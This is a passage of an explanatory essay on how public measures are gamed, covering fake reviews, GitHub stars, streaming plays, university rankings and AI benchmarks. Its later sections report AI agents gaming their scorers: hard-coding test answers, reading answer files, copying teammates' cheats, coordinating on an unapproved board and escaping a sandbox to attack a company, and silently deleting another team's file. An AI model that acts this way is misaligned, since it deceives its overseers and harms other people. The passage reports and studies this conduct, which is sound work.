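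The FTC has also considered whether to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for fake reviews. It accused Rytr, whose AI service included a review generator, of offering a tool likely to flood the market with them. In 2024, the FTC voted 3–2 to bar Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. A year later, after a change of leadership, it reversed that decision. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the new order found that the AI company was not responsible for such reviews. Responsibility now falls mainly on the businesses that buy or post them.

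### The American rule against fake reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) forbids businesses from selling or buying fake reviews and from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It also covers reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, some ways of suppressing bad reviews, and fake followers, plays or likes that a business uses to exaggerate its importance.

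The FTC's rule against fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. A court can impose up to $53,088 per violation, according to the agency's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). A business that buys reviews is liable only if it knew or should have known that they were fake, and a platform isn't liable for merely hosting them.

The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Until then, according to DLA Piper, it had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, a suit against Growth Cave that was mainly about false earnings claims. Two more cases followed in the spring of 2026.

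TruHeight settled the complaint about its employees' reviews. The FTC first announced a $4 million judgment and said it would suspend part of it because the company couldn't pay. The FTC says the final order requires $750,000. If "several thousand" reviews means 3,000, that comes to $250 per review, though the order also covers unsupported claims that the supplements made children taller.

In May 2026, the government sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly posed as local repair businesses across the country. The complaint cites more than 15,000 fictitious Google business profiles, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that employees, relatives and paid reviewers supplied the positive reviews. The FTC alleges that the company used five-star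 reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. For each one-star review, three five-star reviews bring the average to 4.0, and seven bring it to 4.5.

The largest recent payment came from the clothing retailer Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million. The FTC accused Shein of misleading customers about its reviews, as well as about shipping times and cotton. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the order forbids Shein from suppressing negative reviews, and that Shein admits no liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. Hiding bad reviews raises an average just as adding good ones does. If the product with 20 ratings averaging 3.5 had five one-star ratings, hiding them would raise its average to 4.33 without any fake reviews.

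The maximum penalty is large enough to deter almost anyone who expects to be caught. Suppose the review of the $25 product brings ten extra sales, for a profit of about $61 after the cost of the review. A $53,088 penalty would outweigh that profit even if the seller had only a 1 in 870 chance of paying it. But sellers were posting thousands of requests a day in the Facebook groups, and the FTC has brought only a few cases in two years. Many sellers are also hard for the FTC to reach. Of those that could be matched to US trademark records, 84% were in China. Amazon's deletions are probably a more serious threat to most sellers.

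### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

Anyone can add to a popularity count for free. On GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, users can star a project to show appreciation or to find it again. Programmers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024. (This He is Hao He, a computer scientist, not the Sherry He who studied Amazon.) Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

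- **Throwaway accounts.** The account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- **Accounts in lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same projects, with each project getting 25 or more of those stars within 30 days.

A merchant selling fake stars can make its accounts look realistic, but it still has to deliver the stars on time. If it reuses accounts for several customers, those accounts star the same projects at about the same times. Essentially the same pattern can reveal a citation ring.

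StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Many had gone to popular projects that probably hadn't bought any, apparently to make the fake accounts look normal. The team therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of the new stars. This left 3.81 million suspected fake stars across 18,617 projects. Without this filter, a steward could punish projects for stars they never asked for, just as researchers could be punished for citations that someone else planted.

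Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so the team checked the results indirectly. StarScout detected 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had documented. By January 2025, about 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is strong evidence that most of the flagged projects were illegitimate, although GitHub may have removed some for other reasons, such as copyright violations. The team does not consider the patterns sufficient grounds for punishing anyone.

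The 3.81 million stars are only a little over 1% of all stars given in the period, but they were concentrated among projects gaining stars quickly, where programmers were most likely to look for something new. One in six projects that received at least 50 stars in July 2024 had a suspected campaign. Programmers would have come across these campaigns often when browsing for fast-rising projects, but seldom when choosing among established ones.

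Fake stars attracted some real ones, but not for long. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After that, projects with more past fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. The correlation doesn't prove that buying stars backfires, because maintainers who buy them may also neglect their projects.

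Two months is more than enough for some buyers. About 84% of the projects with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, and most of the deleted ones seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Someone who wants people to download a malicious file this week doesn't need a lasting reputation. A start-up may also need only a brief boost, since an investor may look at its star count only once.

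### Plays that nobody listened to

Fake plays on music streaming services directly earn money. Services pay royalties from a limited pool, so fake plays reduce what other artists receive, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. If a service divided $1 million in proportion to plays and didn't notice that 8% were fake, the fraudsters would collect $80,000. Play counts also affect chart rankings.

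A million fake plays would attract attention if they all went to one unknown song, but might not if they were spread across 10,000 songs. Before AI, anyone spreading plays this thinly had to find 10,000 songs. The French streaming service Deezer now receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). These tracks made up more than half of all new tracks at their peak in June 2026, but they account for only 1 to 3% of plays.

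Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI-generated music in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalog. The rate for AI music varied by month, and 85% was its peak (Deezer, 2026). AI music gets 3% of plays, so even at the peak rate, fraudulent plays of AI tracks would be about 2.6% of all plays. That is less than a third of all fraudulent plays, so most of them apparently still go to music made by people.

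Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and withholds royalties for plays it considers fraudulent. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months. Its detector reportedly misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At the current volume, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Those error rates come from Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies, and they cover only the detection of AI music. Deezer doesn't give comparable rates for its judgments about fraudulent plays, on which the 85% figure depends.

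### How rankings inherit errors

A university ranking is usually a *composite*, a weighted sum of other measures. Combining measures can cancel out errors. If five equally weighted measures have independent errors of the same size, the error in the total is only about 45% as large as the error in each. But if all five draw on the same distorted citation data and err in the same direction, combining them doesn't reduce the error. Readers also see only the final rank, so they can't tell which measure was distorted.

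The Academic Ranking of World Universities, usually called the Shanghai ranking, gives 20% of its weight to the number of a university's researchers on Clarivate's Highly Cited list. Clarivate's mistakes and corrections, such as the thousands of recent exclusions, therefore affect the ranking. When the list omitted mathematics for two years, universities lost credit even for their honest highly cited mathematicians.

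Universities can also raise this measure by paying people who are already on the Highly Cited list. In 2011, the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee reported in *Science* that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had offered the Harvard astronomer Robert Kirshner $72,000 a year for an adjunct professorship. Kirshner would have had to spend a week or two a year on campus and add the university to his entry on the list.

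The value of such an arrangement depends on how the ranking turns names into points. The university with the most names gets 100 and the others get a percentage of that. Suppose the leader has 200 names and another university with none signs up ten people. In direct proportion, it would score 5, which adds 1 point to its total after the 20% weighting. However, the ranking adjusts measures that a few universities dominate. Domingo Docampo, who later checked Clarivate's list of mathematicians, found when he reproduced the ranking that the scores followed the square root of the counts. Ten names would then be worth

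100 × √(10/200) × 0.2 ≈ 4.5 points.

Ten names at $72,000 each would cost the university $720,000 a year. If a hundred universities had totals between 12 and 15, those 4.5 points would move the lowest above all the others. Because of the square root, each added name contributes fewer points than the one before. The first would add 1.4 points and the eleventh only 0.2, so a university with little research of its own has the most to gain from buying affiliations.

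The ranking now counts only a researcher's primary affiliation, so a university has to persuade researchers to name it ahead of their real employer. Researchers who agree give up more and take a greater risk. In 2023, *El País* reported that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended one of the world's most cited chemists without pay for 13 years because he had worked for universities in Saudi Arabia and Russia while holding a full-time post in Córdoba.

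A university that hires an eminent scientist isn't always gaming the ranking, because a scientist who moves there, trains students and runs a laboratory improves the university. A part-time visitor may do some of this. The Shanghai ranking gives a university the same credit for a scientist who spends a full career there as for one who only lists it as an affiliation on a form.

### An index of integrity risk

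Lokman Meho, an information scientist at the American University of Beirut, has proposed a Research Integrity Risk Index that ranks universities by combining their rate of retractions with the share of their articles in journals that the major citation indexes have delisted. His *Gaming the Metrics* (2025) examined universities whose output had grown extremely fast while their researchers had become less likely to be first or corresponding authors, who usually lead a study. A university that collects affiliations would show this pattern, because it gets credit for papers that others led.

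These signals are harder to buy than citations, and they can help a reader notice when a university's impressive output deserves a closer look. But the index is itself a composite, and errors in both of its parts carry over into it.

Retractions measure how often someone corrects bad papers as well as how often researchers write them. Suppose two universities publish the same number of papers, and each has 40 unreliable ones. One investigates and gets 30 retracted, while the other ignores complaints until journals retract 5. The more conscientious university then has six times the retraction rate. Fields also differ in how closely people check their papers, so a university with a large medical school may look worse than one that specializes in law.

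Researchers who published in *Science of the Total Environment* before Clarivate delisted it in November 2025 chose a journal that was indexed at the time, and many of their papers are presumably sound. Counting those papers as a sign of risk makes sense for a university that relies heavily on several delisted journals, but not for one with a few articles in each. If governments began to punish universities for poor scores, administrators would also have a reason to resist retractions, which would make the research record worse.

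### Cheap fakes and powerful stewards

The table compares the domains, with citations. The prices come from different years and are for very different things, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Measure | Cost of a fake | Who can verify it | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | About $3, or a generated paper | Anyone can see the reference, but seldom the motive | Clarivate, journals and employers |
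| Amazon reviews | About $19 for a $25 product | Amazon sees the purchase, but not the refund | Amazon and the FTC |
| GitHub stars | An account and a click | Outsiders can see patterns; GitHub also sees internet addresses | GitHub |
| Music plays | An account and automated listening | The streaming service | The service, which can withhold payment |
| Places in the Shanghai ranking | Tens of thousands of dollars a year per name | Anyone can see the affiliation, but seldom the contract | Clarivate and the researcher's main employer |

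The FTC's ban on fake plays and likes might also cover bought plays or stars if the buyer uses them to misrepresent its importance for a commercial purpose.

Making a measure expensive to fake doesn't protect it if faking it earns more than it costs. A fake review costs several times as much as a fake citation, yet sellers buy many fake reviews because a few extra sales cover the cost. Plays are cheap to fake, but Deezer holds both the listening records and the money, so it can refuse payment before a fraudster gains anything. Amazon acts against fake reviews after the sales have happened, and Clarivate may act against fake citations years after an author has won a promotion.

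When the organization that runs a measure is slow to act on manipulation, open data partly makes up for it by letting outsiders investigate. Outsiders could study fake stars across all of GitHub because its activity records are public, and they can trace suspicious references because papers are public. To study fake reviews, researchers had to enter the Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. For music, the public has to rely on the streaming service's own account of how many plays were real.

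## How AI benchmarks and leaderboards are gamed

AI models have public measures too. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming problems with automatic tests. A *leaderboard* ranks models by their benchmark scores, or by votes from people who compare their answers. Customers, investors and journalists use both to judge models they haven't tried, so a company benefits when its model ranks high.

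In the earlier cases, people gamed a measure on behalf of a paper, a product or a song. An AI model takes the test itself, so it can game its score even if its developer doesn't want it to. If a programming test checks a function on only five inputs, a model can write a function that recognizes those inputs and returns the expected answers. A developer that rewards high scores during training may accidentally encourage models to exploit such flaws in the scorer.

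Developers can also raise a model's score themselves. They may train it on the test's questions or answers, which researchers call *contamination*, or test many versions privately and publish only the best result. If a leaderboard relies on votes, anyone who can vote can try to influence the rankings.

### Tests that models have seen before

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are public. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that it released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026.

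Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that programmers fixed in open-source Python software. The model receives the old code and a description of the issue, and must change the code without seeing the tests used to grade the result. The programmers' fix is public, so a model may have been trained on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others about what they remembered of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing the problem's ID and part of a sentence from its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also recalled fixes in detail. The test shows that all three had seen some of the problems before, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but its findings are more credible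 because they also discredit its own model's score and a benchmark it had created.

Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

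That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If the other problems were sound, a model with no knowledge of the hidden tests could score up to about 84%, plus a few lucky passes. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in problems where memory helped more than skill. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly stated roughly when it was added to the software.

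### Wrong answers in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The two organizations wanted questions too hard for the models of the time, so they sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

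The filter favored questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered such a question correctly would be marked wrong. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%.

The reviewers didn't catch all the errors. The research organization FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

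Wrong answer keys in a benchmark make contamination more harmful. On their own, they lower scores but may leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose 16% of the keys are wrong, and two models can correctly answer 80% and 90% of all questions. They will score about 67% and 76%. But if the weaker model has memorized the wrong keys, it gains another 16 points and wins with about 83%.

The makers have revised HLE several times. In 2025, they removed errors that the public had reported and questions that models could easily answer by searching the web. The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a separate version that it keeps correcting with feedback from outside experts and last updated in September 2026. Harder questions from a private reserve have replaced some of the easy ones. Researchers are meant to use HLE-Rolling once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where errors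 in the test hide any further progress.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE in its nine-benchmark Intelligence Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. HLE-Diamond should contain fewer errors, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* does not list it among the index's private tests, so models may still learn its answers. The makers of HLE keep a private set of questions to check for this but say they do not publish models' scores on it.

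Keeping a test private makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from finding errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. After rechecking a sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

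A company may have access to the problems in a private benchmark that tests its own models. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on them, although its access doesn't show that it did.

### How votes become a rating

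On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no answer key, and users can keep asking new questions, so a model can't simply memorize the test.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that also rates players in sports and online games. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that voters prefer the first is

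1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with the same rating, a 57% chance if it leads by 50 points, and a 64% chance if it leads by 100. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as a chain of votes involving other models connects them. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, voters should prefer A to C 76% of the time.

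### Why the best of many scores is too high

Every rating contains some luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating will typically be about 6 points too high or too low (the standard error). If a developer submits the same model many times under different names and keeps only the best rating, they keep the luckiest one. The table shows how much this adds to the rating on average. A standard error of 11 is roughly the uncertainty in an experiment on Arena described below.

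| Identical copies tested | Points gained if the standard error is 6 | Points gained if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 |
| 27 | 12 | 22 |
| 50 | 13 | 25 |

A model with 12 extra points should beat an otherwise equal rival 51.7% of the time. Few users would notice that difference, but it can change the order of models with similar ratings.

The versions a developer tests usually differ. Suppose 27 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 8 points, and luck adds a standard error of 6. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of 10, and the highest will be about 20 points above average. About 13 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters prefer and 7 are luck, a selection effect known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

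### Meta's 27 private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of their models on Arena and published only selected results. Its data from January to March 2025 contained 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

The Llama 4 model that Meta promoted on the leaderboard also differed from the one it released to the public. This was more misleading than a rating raised a few points by luck, because readers could not use the model whose rating they saw. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the promoted model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said they would add the public version and update their policies.

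*The Leaderboard Illusion*, written partly by researchers at Cohere, which competes on Arena, reports two experiments on what private testing could achieve. In the first, two identical copies of a Cohere model submitted to Arena received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. In the second, two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

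Arena replied, correctly, that the difference between the identical copies' ratings was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each rating. But this meant the ranking of the four models between the copies was uncertain too, and a developer who could keep the higher rating would gain four places by luck.

Arena and the researchers also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated 20 versions and found a gain of about 50 points. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 13 points in the table, so Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on an earlier version of the researchers' simulation, objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. For 20 versions to produce a gain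 of 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27, and most of that would have to come from real differences.

Arena considers those real differences harmless, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is persuasive if voters prefer the qualities readers care about. But a version that writes longer, friendlier answers may win votes without being more accurate, and a developer with 27 versions has more chances to find one that voters like.

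Singh and colleagues tested whether a model could be trained to do well specifically on Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a model would gain on Arena itself, but it suggests that developers with more Arena data have an advantage. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

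Arena says its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any developer may submit as many versions as Arena has room for. In its reply, Arena said it planned to state this more clearly and to mark retired models. The researchers had found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly or completely stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

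Arena also planned to label a released model's rating "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. If Arena combined these votes with 3,000 earlier ones, a 12-point advantage from luck would shrink to about 7 points, and further votes would remove the rest. But a developer could avoid the label by testing ten versions at a time, and new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the results of every version tested, which Arena did not plan to do.

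### How many votes it takes to change a rank

As with product ratings, a model's rating is easier to change when it is based on few votes. If a model has won half of 3,000 comparisons against equally rated opponents, about 90 extra wins raise its rating by 10 points. With 30,000 comparisons, the same increase would take about 900.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimated that 20,000 dishonest votes could raise a model by about 4 places on average if the attacker interfered only in comparisons that included it, and by about 10 if the attacker also voted in other comparisons. Votes between two other models can help because they can lower a rival's rating. These figures come from an idealized test in which the attacker knew which models were competing. Voters on Chatbot Arena see unnamed answers, so an attacker would have to work out which model wrote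 each one.

Far fewer votes may be enough to change the top ranks. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few hundred added votes did so. Both estimates can be right because some neighboring models are only a few points apart. The study itself finds that removing a very small fraction of genuine votes can also change the top ranks, so close ranks are unreliable even if nobody cheats. None of these estimates measures how often people rig votes.

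### When a model exploits the scorer

The flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified mostly caused good answers to fail. A scorer that accepts bad answers is easier to exploit than one that rejects good ones, and this risk extends beyond programming tests. On many benchmarks, another AI model decides whether an answer is correct. HLE's maintainers use one of OpenAI's models as the judge and acknowledge that a different judge could decide borderline cases differently. A model trained against a judge could learn to write answers that the judge accepts even when they are wrong.

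AI agents also have tools, so they can look for answers instead of working them out. In a July 2026 evaluation, agents looked for a benchmark's answers outside the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. This kind of gaming can mislead the developer as well as the public. A company may want a high score, but it needs an accurate one if it uses the test to decide whether a model is ready for release.

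### Whether scores still track ability

Benchmarks could have all these problems and still be quite informative. One reason to think so is that models that do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analyzed the results of 29 models and found that a single general factor explained most of the pattern, and that the subject of a question made little difference.

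General ability would produce this result, whereas a few leaked chemistry answers would not make a model better at history. But widespread contamination would also raise scores in every subject, so the result doesn't rule out contamination. Sharma and colleagues add that these questions may not separate the strongest models well, although those are the models readers most want to compare.

Comparing scores on a benchmark before and after a revision gives better evidence. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and false answers, by removing questions that were public or had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. Models scored on average only 2 points lower on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6. If leaked questions had greatly inflated the old scores, the drop should have been larger. The small drop is more reassuring because removing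 easy questions would tend to lower scores anyway. However, this is only one benchmark, and the old version relied on private questions as well as public ones.

The same update to the Intelligence Index made private tests the majority of the index for the first time, and the best *open-weight* model (one whose files anyone can download) went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. That model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the files. The gap is more likely to have grown because the new tests are harder and separate the models more than because open-weight models had done well earlier by training on public test questions. It was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific work, and neither is private.

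The nine benchmarks agree much less about which model is best. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it came first on only three of the nine tests. Five other models led the rest. Some of this disagreement is useful, because a buyer who needs a model for programming may not want the one that knows the most facts. It also means that a different choice of tests or weights could easily reverse a one-point lead. An index that works well across the whole range of models can therefore be poor at picking the best one.

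A score can also rank models correctly but give a misleading idea of how useful they are. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 46%, whereas an older model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The newer tasks differ, and a change can pass tests without being good enough for a maintainer to accept, so the lower score does not mean that models have become worse at programming.

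A model with a very high score can still fail often in real work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models easy questions in groups of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of groups. The researchers, who work at Google, say that ordinary scores hide this unreliability. Much of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four independent questions right about 89% of the time. But agents often have to complete many more steps, and at 97% per step, an agent would have only a 54% chance of completing 20 without a mistake.

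## What changes when AI agents do the optimizing

An agent with a 54% chance of completing a 20-step task has a 98% chance of completing it at least once in five independent tries. Unreliability is a serious fault in an agent that runs a payroll, but someone who uses an agent to inflate a measure can discard the failed attempts.

The fear that agents will degrade public measures rests on six premises:

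1. An agent makes each attempt to raise a measure cheap.
2. One person can run many attempts at once.
3. Agents adapt to feedback.
4. Agents may game a measure that nobody told them to game.
5. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices.
6. Agents also read public measures and act on them.

Even if all six are true, measures won't necessarily become less informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if everyone games a measure equally, scores are inflated but the ranking stays the same, so much depends on whether agents make people's gaming more or less equal.

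### Cheap attempts

An agent saves money only on the parts of a fake that can be done on a computer. Suppose a hired writer charges $500 for a fake paper and a language model produces one for $5. If the paper goes on a free preprint server, the fake becomes 99% cheaper. If it goes in a journal that charges authors $1,000, the total falls only from $1,500 to $1,005. A fake Amazon review hardly gets cheaper, because most of its cost is refunding the reviewer's purchase.

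The best evidence that easier writing has increased the number of papers comes from health research. Anyone can download large health surveys and look for associations in them. If a survey covers 50 diseases and a total of 100 habits and blood measurements, there are 5,000 pairs to test, and each could become a paper without new data. Even if none of the pairs were really connected, about 250 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

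In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), Spick, Onoja and colleagues describe a three-year surge in papers that analyze open health datasets, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings. The team examined 36 datasets. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), the researchers forecast the number of papers from pre-2023 publication trends, then compared the forecast with the actual number. The working group calls the papers formulaic and says the surge may be systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

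This comparison can show a break from the old trend, but not who or what wrote the papers. Chatbots spread around the time of the break, though paper mills could also have discovered these datasets then.

As far as this record shows, it is people who are using language models to write more papers, not autonomous agents. Futurism reports that some people in AI research now put out dozens or sometimes hundreds of papers a year to build a reputation quickly. In *AI research papers are getting better* (Dzieza, 2026), the information scientist Vincent Larivière says people are using AI to generate papers to "pad CVs". These people still choose to submit each paper and put their name on it. An agent could take over much of the submitting too, which would remove one of the few tasks left to the person.

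### Many attempts at once

The clearest case of many agents working together on a measure comes from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Agents in the test also broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

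These were autonomous agents, and a benchmark is a public measure. But they had unusual computing resources and their task was to break into software, so they were better placed than most agents to attack a scorer.

Outside benchmarks, most evidence of coordinated volume involves people using automated tools, such as the merchants who sell GitHub stars. Academic conferences may be the next target. Retraction Watch listed an article in 2026 whose title warns of "denominator gaming" by fully automated scientific agents. A conference's acceptance rate, which readers take as a sign of how selective it is, is the number of accepted papers divided by the number of submissions. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 2,500, and agents then submit another 2,000 hopeless ones. If the conference still accepts 2,500, its acceptance rate falls from 25% to 20.8% and it looks more selective.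 If it keeps its 25% rate, it accepts 3,000 papers, all from the original 10,000, whose chance of acceptance rises to 30%.

Large volumes are also easier to notice. One formulaic health paper looks unremarkable, but thousands produce a break in the trend that the steward can detect by comparing publication counts with a forecast. The steward may then know something is wrong without knowing which papers to remove.

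### Adapting to feedback

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents respond to what a grader accepts. ("Reward hacking" is the usual name for gaming by an AI system.) The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and were instructed not to cheat. In some experiments they could open a shared record of teammates' code, with each entry labeled accepted or rejected.

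A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also copied cheats that had been rejected from the start. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. If agents treated public measures in this way, a list of punished journals would discourage manipulation but also show agents how to do it.

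Agents can also adapt to each other's choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built ACES, a mock online store where an AI shopper sees eight products and buys one. They gave a seller's agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite its product's description without inventing features. Although the product itself was unchanged, it gained between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on which model did the shopping. In three quarters of the cases the new text made no statistically significant difference, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

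Both experiments gave the agents quick, clear feedback, which many public measures don't provide. An agent that checks a star rating every week can try 52 approaches a year, but an agent that waits for a new impact factor can try only one. Clarivate's secret thresholds would make even that result hard to interpret. Google Scholar is much more vulnerable because a fake paper can change its citation counts within a day.

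### Gaming that nobody asked for

The broadest comparison of how often agents cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

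The tracker's scenarios take place in 11 environments. An agent is counted as cheating when it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This harmed its colleagues but didn't raise any number that outsiders rely on. The tracker measures a general readiness to take shortcuts, so we can only guess what the same agents would do with a citation count.

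The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be partly due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be explained by chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers.

There is direct evidence for one kind of public measure, the benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and some read the answers from the test's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores much more than others', which damages a ranking more than the inflated average does.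 One model's score was about five times what it would have been without cheating.

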